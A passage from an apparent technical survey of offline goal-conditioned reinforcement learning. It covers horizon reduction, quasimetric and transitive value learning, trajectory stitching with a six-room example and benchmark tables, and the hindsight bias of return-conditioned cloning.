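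Bootstrapping from further ahead is the simplest way to shorten the horizon. An n-step return replaces the one-step target with

γⁿ × V(sₜ₊ₙ, g),

for goals more than n steps away. Park and colleagues found that this substantially improved both how the methods scaled with data and where they levelled off.

The drawback is that the update uses all n logged actions, good or bad. On the six-room log, the state two steps after "A, to B" is C, and E is unreachable from there. A two-step return therefore gives the move a value of 0 for goal E, the same as Monte Carlo learning, while the one-step update gives 0.9. A larger n shortens the chain of estimates but leaves fewer places where the update can switch from one run to another, so engineers have to tune n for each task.

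Their own method, SHARSA, also shortens the policy's horizon. A behaviour-cloned flow policy proposes intermediate goals, and a critic chooses among them. The critic is trained with SARSA, which bootstraps from the logged next action, so it estimates the value of the logged behaviour rather than the best achievable value. SHARSA still generally scaled better than the other methods they tested. So on very long tasks, keeping the chain of estimates short can matter more than estimating the best policy's values.

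### Intermediate subgoals

A policy can also do poorly on distant goals when its critic is fairly accurate. When a goal is far away, a wrong step does little harm because the next steps can undo it, so good and bad actions have almost equal scores. A small error in the critic then determines which action scores highest.

*HIQL* (Park et al., 2023) splits the policy in two and trains both parts using a single value function V(s, g). This function is learned with an expectile loss that compares each logged state directly with the next one. The high-level policy takes the final goal and proposes a subgoal k steps ahead. It is trained by weighted imitation that favours subgoals with high V(sₜ₊ₖ, g). The low-level policy takes the subgoal instead of the final goal and picks the action, favouring next states with high V(sₜ₊₁, sₜ₊ₖ). When states are images, the high-level policy outputs a compact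 encoding of the subgoal, which the value network learns during its training.

They show the benefit on a line of cells, where the agent can step left or right and the error in V has a standard deviation proportional to the distance. Suppose the goal is 100 steps away and the standard deviation is 10% of the distance. An ordinary policy compares a cell 99 steps from the goal with one 101 steps away. Their values differ by 2, but the error in each has a standard deviation of about 10, so the policy steps the wrong way 44% of the time. With subgoals 10 cells away, the high-level policy compares distances to the goal of 90 and 110, and the low-level policy compares distances to the subgoal of 9 and 11. Each is wrong about 8% of the time, so the chance that either is wrong is at most about 16%.

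Training V requires only states, so it can use recordings without actions, such as videos. Only the low-level policy needs logged actions. However, training without actions cannot separate the effect of a well-chosen action from luck, so V is biased when the environment is random.

HIQL makes better use of a noisy value function, but the noise remains because V still learns by one-step bootstrapping. Discounting makes distant goals harder still. With γ = 0.99 and a goal d = 500 steps away, one step of progress changes γᵈ by only 0.00007, far less than a neural network's error.

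Option-aware temporal abstraction, a 2025 method, addresses this by treating k logged steps as one step with a single discount. Dutenhefner, Shehmar and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, show why no single k works. With a step penalty, the advantage of a subgoal that is Δ steps closer to a goal d steps away is

γ^((d − Δ)/k) × (1 − γ^(Δ/k)) / (1 − γ).

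The first factor is tiny when k is too small for the distance, and the second shrinks as k grows. These are the advantages of a subgoal 25 steps closer to the goal, with γ = 0.99. The values range from −100 to 0.

| Steps treated as one (k) | Goal 50 steps away | Goal 1,000 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

For subgoals much closer than the goal, the best k is about −d × log γ, or 10 for a goal d = 1,000 steps away with γ = 0.99. In measurements on trained networks, the best k also grows with distance, but it differs between robots, peaking at 3 for the ant and 13 for the humanoid.

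Dutenhefner and colleagues therefore add k as an input to the value network. To train the high-level policy, they compute each example's imitation weight at several values of k and average the weights. Since the weights are exponentials of the advantages, the k with the largest advantage dominates the average, so nobody has to know the distance in advance. Across OGBench, this raised HIQL's average success rate by 25 points and beat the fixed-k method by 7 points.

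### Distances that obey the triangle inequality

The methods so far could be used with almost any reward, but goal-reaching has extra structure. If it takes 3 steps to get from s to w and 4 from w to g, the shortest route from s to g cannot take more than 7. A function that satisfies this triangle inequality, is never negative, and is zero from a state to itself is called a quasimetric. Unlike an ordinary distance, it can differ between directions, as it must for a robot that can drop off a ledge but can't climb back.

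Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, learn such a function directly. Yamada, Pence and Singh (2026), in *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry from Finite-Time Reachability*, write the objective as

maximise E[ d(s, g) ], subject to d(s, s′) ≤ 1 for every logged step from s to s′.

Maximising the distances still finds short routes because the constraints limit how large they can be. In the six rooms, the logged moves give d(A, B) ≤ 1 and d(B, E) ≤ 1, so the triangle inequality gives d(A, E) ≤ 2. No constraint requires a smaller value, so the maximisation raises d(A, E) to exactly 2. Under the arrival reward, a two-step route has a return of 0.9, which is the value that implicit Q-learning approaches as κ approaches 1.

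Every logged path from s to g caps the learned distance at the path's length, and the shortest path sets the lowest cap. With deterministic moves, enough data and a flexible enough network, the learned distance is therefore the temporal distance. Like Q-learning, the method describes the best achievable behaviour, but it needs no reward, discount factor or maximum over actions, and it doesn't train an estimate to match another estimate from one step later. The two methods also handle missing data differently. If nobody in the data opened a door, the door adds no constraint, so the objective makes the route through it long, whereas Q-learning's maximum might make it look short.

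The triangle inequality has to hold for every triple of states, which training on examples can't ensure, so researchers build it into the network. One way is to encode two states as vectors x and y and define the distance from x to y as the largest amount by which any entry of x exceeds the same entry of y, or 0 if none does. The distance from (3, 1) to (1, 2) is 2, and the distance back is 1. Going through a third vector can't be shorter, because the difference in any entry is the sum of the differences along the way.

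The logged steps limit distances only along motions in the log, and the network must fill in the rest. A later variant instead requires the distance to change at a rate of exactly 1 everywhere, which assumes that the agent can move equally fast in every direction. This doesn't hold for a car, which can't move directly sideways but can shift slightly to one side if the driver turns, goes forward, turns back and reverses. Yamada and colleagues estimate from the log which displacements are possible within a short time. They require the largest predicted drop in distance over those displacements to equal the time spent, and add a condition at walls that discourages predicted shortcuts through them. Their method does better than the earlier quasimetric methods on most OGBench tasks.

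Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, combine a quasimetric network with multistep returns. They write the value as e^(−d) and use the update

e^(−d((s, a), g)) ← γᵏ × e^(−d(w, g)),

where w is a waypoint k steps later in the same run. They usually draw k from a geometric distribution and sometimes set it to 1. On a giant humanoid maze with a log of short runs, this mixture succeeded in 26.5% of attempts. Using k = 1 every time gave 0%, and using k = 50 every time gave 1.7%.

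They also train the distance from a state s to the pair (s, a) towards zero, since choosing an action takes no time. The triangle inequality then gives d(s, g) ≤ d((s, a), g) for every action a, so a state's distance can't exceed that of its best action. This has the effect of a maximum over actions without computing one. Unlike in implicit Q-learning, the loss also pairs states with actions logged in other states. Their guarantee is weaker than that of the original quasimetric objective. With finitely many states and full coverage, the new policy does at least as well as the logged behaviour, but it may not be optimal.

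### Joining two halves

Transitive RL uses the triangle inequality as an update rule instead of building it into the network. Park and colleagues discount the first step as well, so a route of d steps has the value γᵈ, and the best route from A to E is worth 0.81 instead of 0.9. With this convention, adding distances means multiplying values, and the triangle inequality becomes V(s, g) ≥ V(s, w) × V(w, g). The ideal update is

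- V(s, g) = 1 if s is the goal;
- V(s, g) = γ if one action leads from s to g;
- otherwise, V(s, g) ← the largest V(s, w) × V(w, g) over all states w.

This is the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, and its use for goal-reaching dates to Kaelbling's 1993 paper. In the six rooms, w = B gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With neural networks, the rule had worked only in toy environments, because maximising over every state in the log selects the subgoal whose value the network overestimates most.

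Transitive RL makes two changes. It replaces the maximum with the expectile loss from implicit Q-learning, and it considers only subgoals that lie between the state and the goal in the same run. For positions i < k < j of one run, the update is

Q(sᵢ, aᵢ, sⱼ) ← Q(sᵢ, aᵢ, sₖ) × Q(sₖ, aₖ, sⱼ),

with γ in place of a factor that covers a single step. A random state from the log is rarely on the way to the goal, so finding a useful one would take a much higher κ, which makes training unstable. Park and colleagues found that random subgoals lowered performance substantially.

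The learner can still improve on the run it is training on. Suppose a fourth run goes from A to B, wanders for eight moves before returning to B, and then goes to E. It took ten moves, so copying its length gives a value of 0.35. But if the update splits the run at the second visit to B, it multiplies the value of getting from A to B, which takes one move in run 1, by the value of the last move. This gives 0.81, the value of the route without the detour.

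The rule is appealing because it needs few updates in sequence. Once the values for single steps are right, one round of updates gives values for two steps, the next for four, and the next for eight. A 3,000-step route needs 12 rounds, compared with about 3,000 for one-step bootstrapping. Transitive RL picks its split points at random, so the pieces are usually unequal. A two-part proof shows that this adds few rounds.

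1. When a random point splits n steps in two, the longer piece averages at most 3n/4 steps.
2. Each round therefore shortens the longest remaining piece to three quarters of its length or less on average, and the expected number of rounds is at most log n / log(4/3).

For 3,000 steps that is just under 28.

A short chain can still accumulate a large error, because each join adds the errors of both halves. If every fitted distance came out one step too long, a 1,000-step route would accumulate 999 steps of error whether the learner worked step by step or by halves. Halving helps when errors grow with distance, as Park and colleagues observed in their work on HIQL. If every fit overshoots by 1% of the distance, learning step by step accumulates 1% of 1 + 2 + … + 1,000, or about 5,000 steps of error. Learning by halves adds 10 steps at each of ten levels, for a total of 100.

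Transitive RL matched the best n-step method on each of three very long tasks, with no need to tune n. But on the giant humanoid maze, plain regression on logged distances did equally well.

### Repairs to Transitive RL

*GTRL* (Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) states as a proposition that, under the restriction to one run, the pair (s, g) never receives a training target if no run visits s and later g. Room A with goal E is such a pair. The rule that joins routes never joins run 1 to run 2, so the value for that pair depends entirely on how the network generalises.

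The remedy brings back one-step bootstrapping alongside the halving rule. Half of the goals now come from anywhere in the log. If a goal does not lie ahead in the same run, the target is γ × Q(s′, a′, g), where a′ is the action logged at s′. If it does, the learner uses the larger of this target and the halving rule's target. Expectile regression with κ = 0.7 applies only to goals ahead in the same run. Other goals use κ = 0.5, which averages over what the environment does next and so avoids treating a lucky outcome as something the agent chose. A further weight corrects for relabelling in random environments.

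Removing the goals from elsewhere in the log lowered success rates by up to 61 points on deterministic tasks. But including them does not give the best achievable value, because the method bootstraps from logged next actions. On the six-room log, the new target for "A, to B" and goal E is therefore 0, as it would be for C-learning with logged next actions.

*Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) introduces DCRL, which learns from short pieces of a run before long ones. Transitive RL draws long and short pieces at random, so it often updates a long estimate from estimates for the two halves that are still wrong. DCRL takes a piece of a run, splits it at the midpoint, and keeps splitting the halves down to single steps, which forms a tree. It trains on the single steps first, then on pairs of steps, and so on up to the whole piece. To keep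 batches varied, it works through 128 trees at once.

The joins use the midpoint as it is, without favouring better subgoals, so they learn from the data only how long the logged route took. A separate loss does the maximising. It pushes the estimate towards shorter routes by bootstrapping from n steps ahead, with goals drawn partly from the whole log and κ above 0.5.

Jeon and Lee also compare the longest chain of estimates behind a single value. For a 3,000-step route, their formulas and the bound for random splits give these numbers.

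| Update | Longest chain of estimates |
|---|---|
| One-step bootstrapping | 2,999 |
| 50-step returns | 59 |
| Transitive RL, random splits, on average | under 28 |
| Transitive RL, random splits, worst case | about 3,000 |
| Midpoint splits | 12 |
| Midpoint splits with 50-step returns | 6 |

With n = 64 for every method, DCRL's error on the combination lock stayed almost flat as the lock grew to 2,048 states, while the errors of n-step bootstrapping and Transitive RL with n-step returns rose quickly.

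The order of training matters more than where the splits fall. On the giant humanoid maze, DCRL scored 93 with midpoints and 92 with random split points, but only 18 when it trained on the long pieces before the short ones. Both losses are necessary. Averaged over ten standard OGBench environments, the full method scored 68, compared with 39 without the trees and 45 without the loss for finding shorter routes. Choosing the best subgoal at each join instead of the midpoint lowered the score to 62, which is consistent with the view that maximising over noisy estimates hurts performance.

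The length of the horizon does not fully explain how the methods compare. Methods with a two-level policy still beat DCRL on tasks that involve moving several cubes, although those tasks take fewer steps than the giant maze in which DCRL does best. Jeon and Lee do not determine when subgoals help for reasons other than distance.

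## Reaching goals that no single trajectory reached

Transitive RL joins two halves of one run, so it cannot take an agent from room A to room E, because no run contains both rooms. The agent has to stitch, or combine parts of different runs. In a large log, most goals share no run with the agent's starting state. If a log holds 1,000 runs of 1,000 states each, each state shares its run with fewer than one in a thousand of the others.

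Park and colleagues call this goal stitching. They distinguish it from the stitching usually discussed in offline reinforcement learning, which repairs poor data by replacing the bad part of one run with the good part of another. Goal stitching is useful even when every run is perfect. For example, a robot arm trained only on expert moves of single cubes could learn to move two cubes in one episode.

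In *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) distinguish three abilities that researchers call stitching: finding rare short routes by recombining data, evaluating and improving policies other than the logged ones, and connecting two states that the logged policies would never connect, however many runs they produced. They study the third, which is the one needed to get from A to E.

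### Runs that meet and runs that only pass nearby

In exact stitching, as Bortkiewicz and colleagues define it, one run goes from the start to a waypoint, another goes from that waypoint to the goal, and no run covers the whole route. The route between rooms A and E is an example, because runs 1 and 2 both visit B. In generalised stitching, the runs share no waypoint. This would happen if B were a large hall that run 1 crossed along the north wall and run 2 along the south wall. An agent could combine these runs only by recognising that the two sides of the hall are close together.

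Bortkiewicz and colleagues compare an ant crawling on a sheet of paper, which often crosses its own path, with a fly in an empty room, which almost never does. A robot whose state is a list of 28 numbers is like the fly. Its runs rarely cross, so nearly all of its stitching is generalised. Bootstrapping passes values back along each run, but values pass between runs only if the network gives similar states similar values.

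### Which updates train the pair A and E

In the six rooms the runs do meet, so we can work out what each method learns about the move from A to B when the goal is E.

| Learner | Where its goals come from | Effect on the value of "A, to B" for goal E |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | Later in the same run | None |
| Transitive RL | Later in the same run | None |
| Implicit Q-learning | Later in the same run | None |
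| Contrastive critic | Same run as positives, other runs as negatives | Pushes it towards 0 |
| Bootstrapping from the logged next action | Whole log | Moves it to 0 |
| Two-step return | Whole log | Moves it to 0 |
| Bootstrapping, averaged next action | Whole log | Moves it to 0.45 |
| Implicit Q-learning, κ close to 1 | Whole log | Moves it to nearly 0.9 |

For a clone, the table refers to the probability of the move instead of its value. "None" means that the answer depends entirely on how the network generalises.

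Implicit Q-learning appears twice because bootstrapping alone is not enough. The critic must also train on a step from A with E as the goal, which happens only if the goal is taken from another run. Even then, an update that follows run 1 past B reaches C instead of E.

The policy needs such examples too, which is a reason to draw some of its goals from the whole log, as OGBench's reference code does for mazes with short runs.

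### Why a bigger log does not help a clone

Suppose the log comes from two walkers, one who always goes from A through B to C, and one who always goes from D through B to E. Cloning their moves without goals gives a single policy that turns towards C or E equally often in B. Ghugare and colleagues restate a classic result that this pooled policy visits every room as often as the walkers do, but it pairs earlier rooms with later ones differently. After the move from A to B with γ = 0.9, the walkers' futures are 10% B and 90% C, while the pooled policy's are 10% B, 45% C and 45% E. No walker in the log goes from A to E, however large the log is.

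Ghugare and colleagues measure stitching as the gap between an agent's success on state-goal pairs drawn from the log and its success on pairs drawn from the pooled policy. They call the ability to close this gap combinatorial generalisation. Supervised learning's usual guarantees don't apply to A and E, because they cover only test examples drawn the same way as the training examples.

This also helps explain why the two-layer behavioural cloning network in the RvS study did so well in ant mazes that were supposed to require stitching. Ghugare and colleagues found that in these D4RL datasets, most of the start and goal pairs used for testing occur together in a single training trajectory.

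They then collected new logs in point and ant mazes of the same three sizes. Each data-collecting policy stayed in its own region, and each test goal lay in a different region from the agent's starting position. The RvS clone and the Decision Transformer struggled. In the point mazes, increasing the log from one million steps to ten million barely helped the Decision Transformer, and adding layers, up to six, had no effect. *QHyer* illustrates the same failure in the medium ant maze, where a Decision Transformer headed towards the wrong corner while implicit Q-learning reached the goal.

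### Giving the clone the missing examples

If the log has no examples that pair A with E, a program can create them. Ghugare and colleagues do this with a method they call temporal data augmentation, which adds about five lines to an ordinary cloning program.

1. Before training, sort all logged states into groups of nearby states with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.
2. For some of the training examples, pick a random state w from the same group as the goal.
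3. Replace the goal with a state that came later in w's run.

One training example is the step "A, to B" with goal B. Room B also occurs in run 2, so w may be that visit, which is followed by E. The new example, which the clone lacked, has the agent in A, the goal E and the move to B. The step "A, to F" is never given E as its goal, because no run leaves F. The clone therefore learns the right move in A without a critic.

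The method assumes that the agent can move quickly between states with similar coordinates. This can fail at a thin wall, where positions on opposite sides may fall into the same group. Ghugare and colleagues prove that replacing the goal once approximately samples the goals of a policy that switches runs once, provided the logged policies reach nearby states with similar probabilities. A route made of eight pieces would need seven switches, so the network still has to generalise from shorter combinations.

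On the new maze logs, augmentation improved the RvS clone on five of six tasks. Clustering on the agent's position alone, instead of the full state, improved results further. With camera images, augmentation still improved the RvS clone on all four tasks and the Decision Transformer on three, even though pixel distance is a crude measure of similarity. The largest gain across all ten environments was a factor of 2.5.

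Augmentation doesn't rank the routes it creates. In the building where F opens onto a long corridor to E, the log contains "A, to F" with goal E, and augmentation adds "A, to B" with the same goal. A clone copies both, although the route through F takes eight moves and the route through B takes two.

### Swapping goals and checking whether they are reachable

*Swapped goal-conditioned offline reinforcement learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler rule, which gives a logged step a goal from any other run and recomputes the reward. The method needs no measure of nearness because it assumes that every goal in an environment can be reached from every state. This assumption fails in the six rooms, where swapping produces "A, to F" with goal E as readily as "A, to B" with goal E.

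An imitator would copy both moves. Yang and colleagues therefore train a bootstrapped critic on the swapped goals and keep the policy close to the logged actions. The critic passes values back through any "hub state" that several runs share. Goal swapping thus supplies a reward maximiser with goals from the whole log, but it does not fix supervised learning by itself. They report that their method beat earlier ones on a wide range of benchmark tasks, and that goal swapping improved it further.

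In *MGDA*, Lei, Zhang and Wang (2025) start from temporal data augmentation and add a check that the new goal is reachable. They train a model that predicts the next state from a state and an action. A state counts as near the goal only if the model predicts that one step from it lands within a small tolerance of the goal. A state on the far side of a wall should fail this test. The check depends on the model being accurate around the goal, so they train it to change its predictions only slightly when its inputs change slightly.

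They added the new goals to four weighted-imitation methods: WGCSL, GoFAR, SMORE and DWSL, which weights actions by an estimate of the distance to the goal. Without the new goals, all four did poorly on the medium and large versions of Ghugare and colleagues' point mazes. This is surprising for WGCSL and GoFAR, because their value functions can pass information between runs. A likely reason is that the policies still imitated examples whose goals came from the same run as the action.

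The table shows how DWSL's success rate depends on the amount of data and on the new goals.

| Maze | 100,000 steps | 100 million steps | 100,000 steps, new goals | 100 million steps, new goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50.2 | 63.7 | 72.4 | 91.2 |
| Medium | 21.3 | 28.3 | 52.6 | 63.4 |
| Large | 11.3 | 21.3 | 36.7 | 56.1 |

A thousandfold increase in data added between 7 and 14 points to DWSL's score, so Lei and colleagues' conclusion that more data does not improve DWSL is a little too strong. But the new goals added more, between 22 and 31 points with the smallest log.

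Their version also beat goal swapping and temporal data augmentation in all three mazes. Swapping did badly throughout, as one would expect when an imitator is trained on unreachable goals. The evidence for the smoothness constraint on the model is weaker. The constraint helped in eight of twelve comparisons, made no difference in two and hurt in two. With camera images, the gains in the larger mazes were sometimes very small.

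### Joining routes with a Q-value or a search

Other methods leave the goals unchanged. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) adds a maximised Q-value to behaviour cloning, so the policy still learns by imitation but is directed towards the highest value that the data support.

A planner can also combine runs after training. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) chooses landmark states from the log and connects them in a graph, using a learned value function to estimate distances between neighbouring landmarks. A shortest-path algorithm then picks the landmarks between the start and the goal, and the policy heads for each in turn. The value function and the policy are trained only on goals from a short stretch of the same run, so neither is trained on A paired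 with E. In the six rooms, the search would connect A to B using run 1 and B to E using run 2.

### Carrying boxes across a grid

The table for the six rooms suggests that a Monte Carlo critic can't stitch. Bortkiewicz and colleagues tested whether this is still true when the critic is a neural network that can generalise. They built a square grid without walls, in which an agent picks up boxes and carries them to targets. Its six actions are four moves, lifting and dropping, and it can't get stuck. The states are discrete, so the researchers can tell whether the agent has been in one before, even when there are very many. Three boxes can be arranged on a 4 × 4 grid in 560 ways, and eight boxes can be arranged on a 5 × 5 grid in more than a million.

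They designed two tests.

- In Quarters, which tests exact stitching, the boxes start in one quarter of the board during training, and the agent has to move them to an adjacent quarter. At test time the targets are in the diagonally opposite quarter. The agent has practised both halves of the journey but never the whole.
- In Few-to-Many, which tests generalised stitching, some boxes already sit on their targets when a training episode starts. At test time none do, so the agent has to move more boxes than any training task required.

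The tests also differ in whether the agent can stay among states seen in training. In Few-to-Many it can, because the targets are part of the goal, not the state, so only the combination of state and goal is new. Bortkiewicz and colleagues call such a test closed. Quarters is open, meaning that a sensible attempt may pass through box arrangements that never occurred in training.

They compared bootstrapped and Monte Carlo versions of both Q-learning and C-learning, along with a contrastive critic. All five gathered their own data, 500 million steps in total. With no separate policy network, the agents drew actions at random, favouring those the critic scored highly, so the results reflect the critic and not the policy extraction step. Each result summarises five training runs.

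In the Quarters task with one box on a 6 × 6 grid, bootstrapped Q-learning was nearly perfect on both the training task and the diagonal test, while the contrastive and Monte Carlo C-learning agents did much worse on the test than in training. With more boxes, only the bootstrapped agent still had much success, and with four boxes it too fell to 0% on the test. Bortkiewicz and colleagues traced many of these failures to one mistake. The agent should first carry every box to an adjacent quarter, but it sometimes carries one box straight towards the diagonal quarter while the others stay behind. The boxes are then spread over quarters in a way that never happened in training, and the critic's scores for such arrangements are unreliable.

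In the Few-to-Many test, agents on a 5 × 5 grid with three boxes trained on moving two and were tested on moving all three. Every method except Monte Carlo Q-learning did nearly as well on the test as in training, and bootstrapped Q-learning showed almost no difference. Monte Carlo Q-learning did poorly, which Bortkiewicz and colleagues attribute mainly to weak exploration. The contrastive critic also did well when trained on moving three boxes and tested on moving four, although its loss has no mechanism for combining trajectories.

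They then replaced the critic's two layers of 256 units with two blocks of four layers, each 1,024 units wide. The larger networks raised test performance and brought it closer to training performance for both kinds of learner. The contrastive critic, Monte Carlo Q-learning and bootstrapped C-learning gained most. Bortkiewicz and colleagues conclude that the difference between bootstrapped and Monte Carlo learners is much smaller than the difference between small and large networks. The version published in 2026, *Is Temporal-Difference Learning the Only Path to Stitching in RL?*, makes the weaker claim that the difference between the two kinds of learner narrows as networks grow.

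The caution is justified, because they tested network size only in Few-to-Many, where all the states are familiar. Nobody has shown that the four-box Quarters agent would succeed with a larger critic. Online data collection may also have made Few-to-Many easier than it looks. An agent in training can pick up a box that started on its target, and relabelling could turn such a run into an example of moving all three boxes. An offline learner has only the examples already in its log.

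They also tried a contrastive critic built on a quasimetric, which enforces the triangle inequality. It learned more slowly and did worse than the ordinary contrastive critic. They suspect this is because every move in the grid is as easy to undo as to make, so a distance that may differ by direction adds nothing useful.

### The same mazes with shorter runs

OGBench supplies a fixed log of long runs and another of short runs for the same maze. In the long runs, an agent visits one random goal after another. The short runs each span at most four cells, so a test route can require joining up to eight of them. The table gives success rates with the long runs, then with the short ones. Implicit V-learning combines the state-only value learning that HIQL uses with a single-level policy.

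| Maze | GCBC | Contrastive | Implicit V-learning | Implicit Q-learning | Quasimetric | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, medium | 9 → 23 | 29 → 0 | 63 → 70 | 53 → 21 | 82 → 80 | 79 → 74 |
| Point, large | 29 → 7 | 39 → 0 | 45 → 12 | 34 → 31 | 86 → 84 | 58 → 13 |
| Ant, medium | 29 → 45 | 95 → 53 | 72 → 44 | 71 → 29 | 88 → 59 | 96 → 94 |
| Ant, large | 24 → 3 | 83 → 11 | 16 → 18 | 34 → 7 | 75 → 18 | 91 → 67 |

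Park and colleagues conclude that methods that estimate the best achievable value stitch better than methods that estimate the value of the logged behaviour, such as contrastive learning. The point mazes support this conclusion most clearly. Moving a dot takes no skill, so failures there are mostly failures to find the route. The contrastive agent's score fell to 0 in both mazes, while the quasimetric agent's score barely dropped, probably because its network obeys the triangle inequality and so combines runs automatically.

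In the large ant maze, the learning rule makes much less difference. On short runs, the three single-level methods that estimate the best achievable value scored 18, 7 and 18, against 11 for contrastive learning. HIQL scored 67 with the same kind of value function as implicit V-learning, so most of its advantage comes from splitting the policy into two levels. But in the giant ant maze, HIQL fell from 65 to 2 and every other method scored 0.

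Replacing long runs with short ones changes more than the need to stitch. The clone improved in both medium mazes, perhaps because short runs go straight to their goals, while long runs pass through many places and give the clone detours to copy. In an open arena where a four-legged robot dribbles a ball, some short runs show the robot walking without the ball and others show it dribbling, and the task requires both. With the short runs, the clone's score rose from 5 to 24, the highest of the six methods on that data, and HIQL's fell from 58 to 15.

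### Reconciling the grid with the mazes

The contrastive critic stitched in Few-to-Many but scored 0 in the point mazes. The difference in data probably explains much of this. The grid agents could practise for 500 million steps and were tested only among states they had already visited. An agent that collects its own data can also learn from its failures, because relabelling turns them into new examples, whereas the dataset in OGBench is fixed.

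Both studies show that bootstrapping is not sufficient for stitching. The bootstrapped method ended at 0% with four boxes, and implicit Q-learning, which also bootstraps, scored 7 in the large ant maze. Bootstrapping is not strictly necessary either, since the contrastive critic succeeded without it in Few-to-Many, and the survival critic, which also does not bootstrap, reached 31 on the short runs of the large ant maze. The case for bootstrapping is strongest in one-box Quarters, where the agent must combine two familiar journeys that share a waypoint and the route stays among familiar states.

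Only experiments with agents that collect their own data support the claim that network size matters more than the learning rule. The offline evidence so far is thin and mostly against it. Extra layers did not improve Ghugare and colleagues' Decision Transformer, and in preliminary OGBench runs Wang and colleagues found that deeper contrastive agents often did worse than agents with four layers. An engineer with a fixed log of short runs therefore has better evidence for drawing goals from the whole log, bootstrapping, and using a two-level policy than for enlarging a Monte Carlo critic.

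## When success in the log was luck

So far, every move in the six rooms has had one certain outcome. Suppose instead that room A has two exits. One leads to B, from which the agent can walk to E. The other is a chute, which drops the agent into E one time in ten and into the dead end F otherwise. The log contains 100 runs from A. The agent took the chute in 90 of them, reaching E nine times and F 81 times, and walked through B to E in the other ten.

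Relabelling pairs each move with every room that its run later reached. Nine chute moves therefore get E as their goal and look like demonstrations of how to reach it. The 81 failures become demonstrations of how to reach F. No example records that the agent took the chute and missed E. Relabelling thus attributes a chance outcome to the action, an error researchers call hindsight bias.

This log contains 19 training examples from room A with goal E, and nine of them are chute moves. A clone trained on it takes the chute 47% of the time and reaches E in 57% of attempts. The logged behaviour reached E in 19% of runs, and an agent that always walked would always reach it. Training on a larger log with the same proportions produces the same clone.

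The failures affect the clone indirectly, by leaving only nine chute examples for goal E instead of 90. The clone weights each action by its logged frequency times its true chance of success, which accounts for unlucky runs, so Russo's theorem still holds and the clone beats the log. It does badly here because the log took the worse exit so often.

### Asking for a whole run's result

The chute example involves only one move. In a longer run, chance can affect the outcome at every step, and the label describes the whole run. If the label is simply "this run succeeded", the clone still weights each action by its average chance of success, but it loses this protection against luck if the label is a particular return.

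Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give small examples of how lucky outcomes in the log can mislead a clone. In one, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.9, and a gamble gives 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The log contains both equally often, so its average reward is 0.5. Only the gamble gives 1, so a clone conditioned on a reward of 1 always gambles and averages 0.1.

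Conditioning on a return of 0.9 fixes that clone, but in another of their examples no target return works. The good action returns 1 with probability 0.9 and makes up 10% of the log. The bad action returns 1 with probability 0.1 and makes up the other 90%. The log's successes are therefore split evenly between the two actions, so a clone conditioned on a return of 1 picks each half the time and averages 0.5, while the best policy averages 0.9. Conditioning on 0, the only other return in the log, does worse.

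Goal-reaching has the same problem when the command includes a number of steps, as it can in upside-down reinforcement learning. Only the chute has taken the agent from A to E in one step, so a clone asked for E in one step always jumps and succeeds 10% of the time. A clone asked for E in two steps always walks and always succeeds, so the user has to know which request to make.

Russo describes how to keep the guarantee when rewards are not simply success or failure, by scaling returns to between 0 and 1 and marking each run as a success with probability equal to its return. In the example where the safe option returns 0.9, the clone then chooses that option 90% of the time and averages 0.82.

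Practitioners more often count a run as a success if its return passes a threshold. Russo tests this on a choice among 100 arms. One arm averages 0.9 and varies little. The other 99 average 0.5, with payoffs bunched near 0 and 1. The good arm passes a threshold of 0.8 in 92% of pulls, and a typical other arm in 30%, so the threshold separates them more sharply than the averages do. At a threshold of 0.99, the good arm passes in about 1.5% of pulls and a typical other arm in 6%. Very high thresholds therefore select volatile arms, and a policy cloned from the successful runs is worse than the logged behaviour.

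### When imitating outcomes finds the best policy

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a guarantee for return-conditioned cloning with unlimited data, under three conditions.

1. From every starting state, at least a share α of the logged runs earned exactly the return that the user requests.
2. Every action has a usual outcome in every state, and departs from it with probability at most ε.
3. The requested return falls by the reward received at each step, which a program can ensure by keeping a running total.

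For runs of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, a suitable request then gives a clone whose return is within

ε × (1/α + 3) × H²

of the best policy's. If nothing is random, ε is zero and the clone is optimal. A little randomness spoils this quickly. With 50 steps, one surprise in a thousand moves and a tenth of the runs earning the requested return, the bound is 32.5 out of a possible 50. If only one run in a hundred earned it, the bound exceeds 50 and guarantees nothing.

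The first condition can fail even when the environment is deterministic. In another of their examples, the agent chooses between two branches, then collects a reward at each step for as long as it keeps making the right choice. The better branch gives 1 per step and the worse one 0.5, but the logged agent made the right choice 10% of the time on the better branch and 50% of the time on the worse. A clone given a target total of 3 picks the better branch only 6% of the time. Only targets above H/2, where H is the maximum number of steps, favour that branch, and for H = 20 at most one logged run in ten billion reaches such a total. Bootstrapping avoids this problem because it needs only the individual steps.

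*You Can't Count on Luck* gives an exact condition for a clone to reach its goal every time, assuming the clone can use the whole history of its run and the goal occurs in the log. The clone does so if and only if learning that a run reached the goal would not change the forecast of how the environment responded along the way. The chute fails this condition because the chance of landing in E is 0.1 before the drop, but 1 given that the run reached E through the chute. The condition requires certain success, so it also fails when every route to the goal is risky, even if no policy could do better.

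### Nearly deterministic worlds

Many simulated robots are almost deterministic, so it matters whether a little noise does only a little harm. Štrupl and colleagues study this for upside-down reinforcement learning, GCSL and online Decision Transformers, which they treat as versions of repeated cloning. A Decision Transformer trained on a fixed log corresponds to a single round of cloning.

For a finite world with unlimited data, they prove that the success rate changes continuously as noise enters a deterministic world. Near-deterministic worlds therefore give near-best policies after any finite number of rounds. In the limit of endless rounds, they could prove this only in two special cases:

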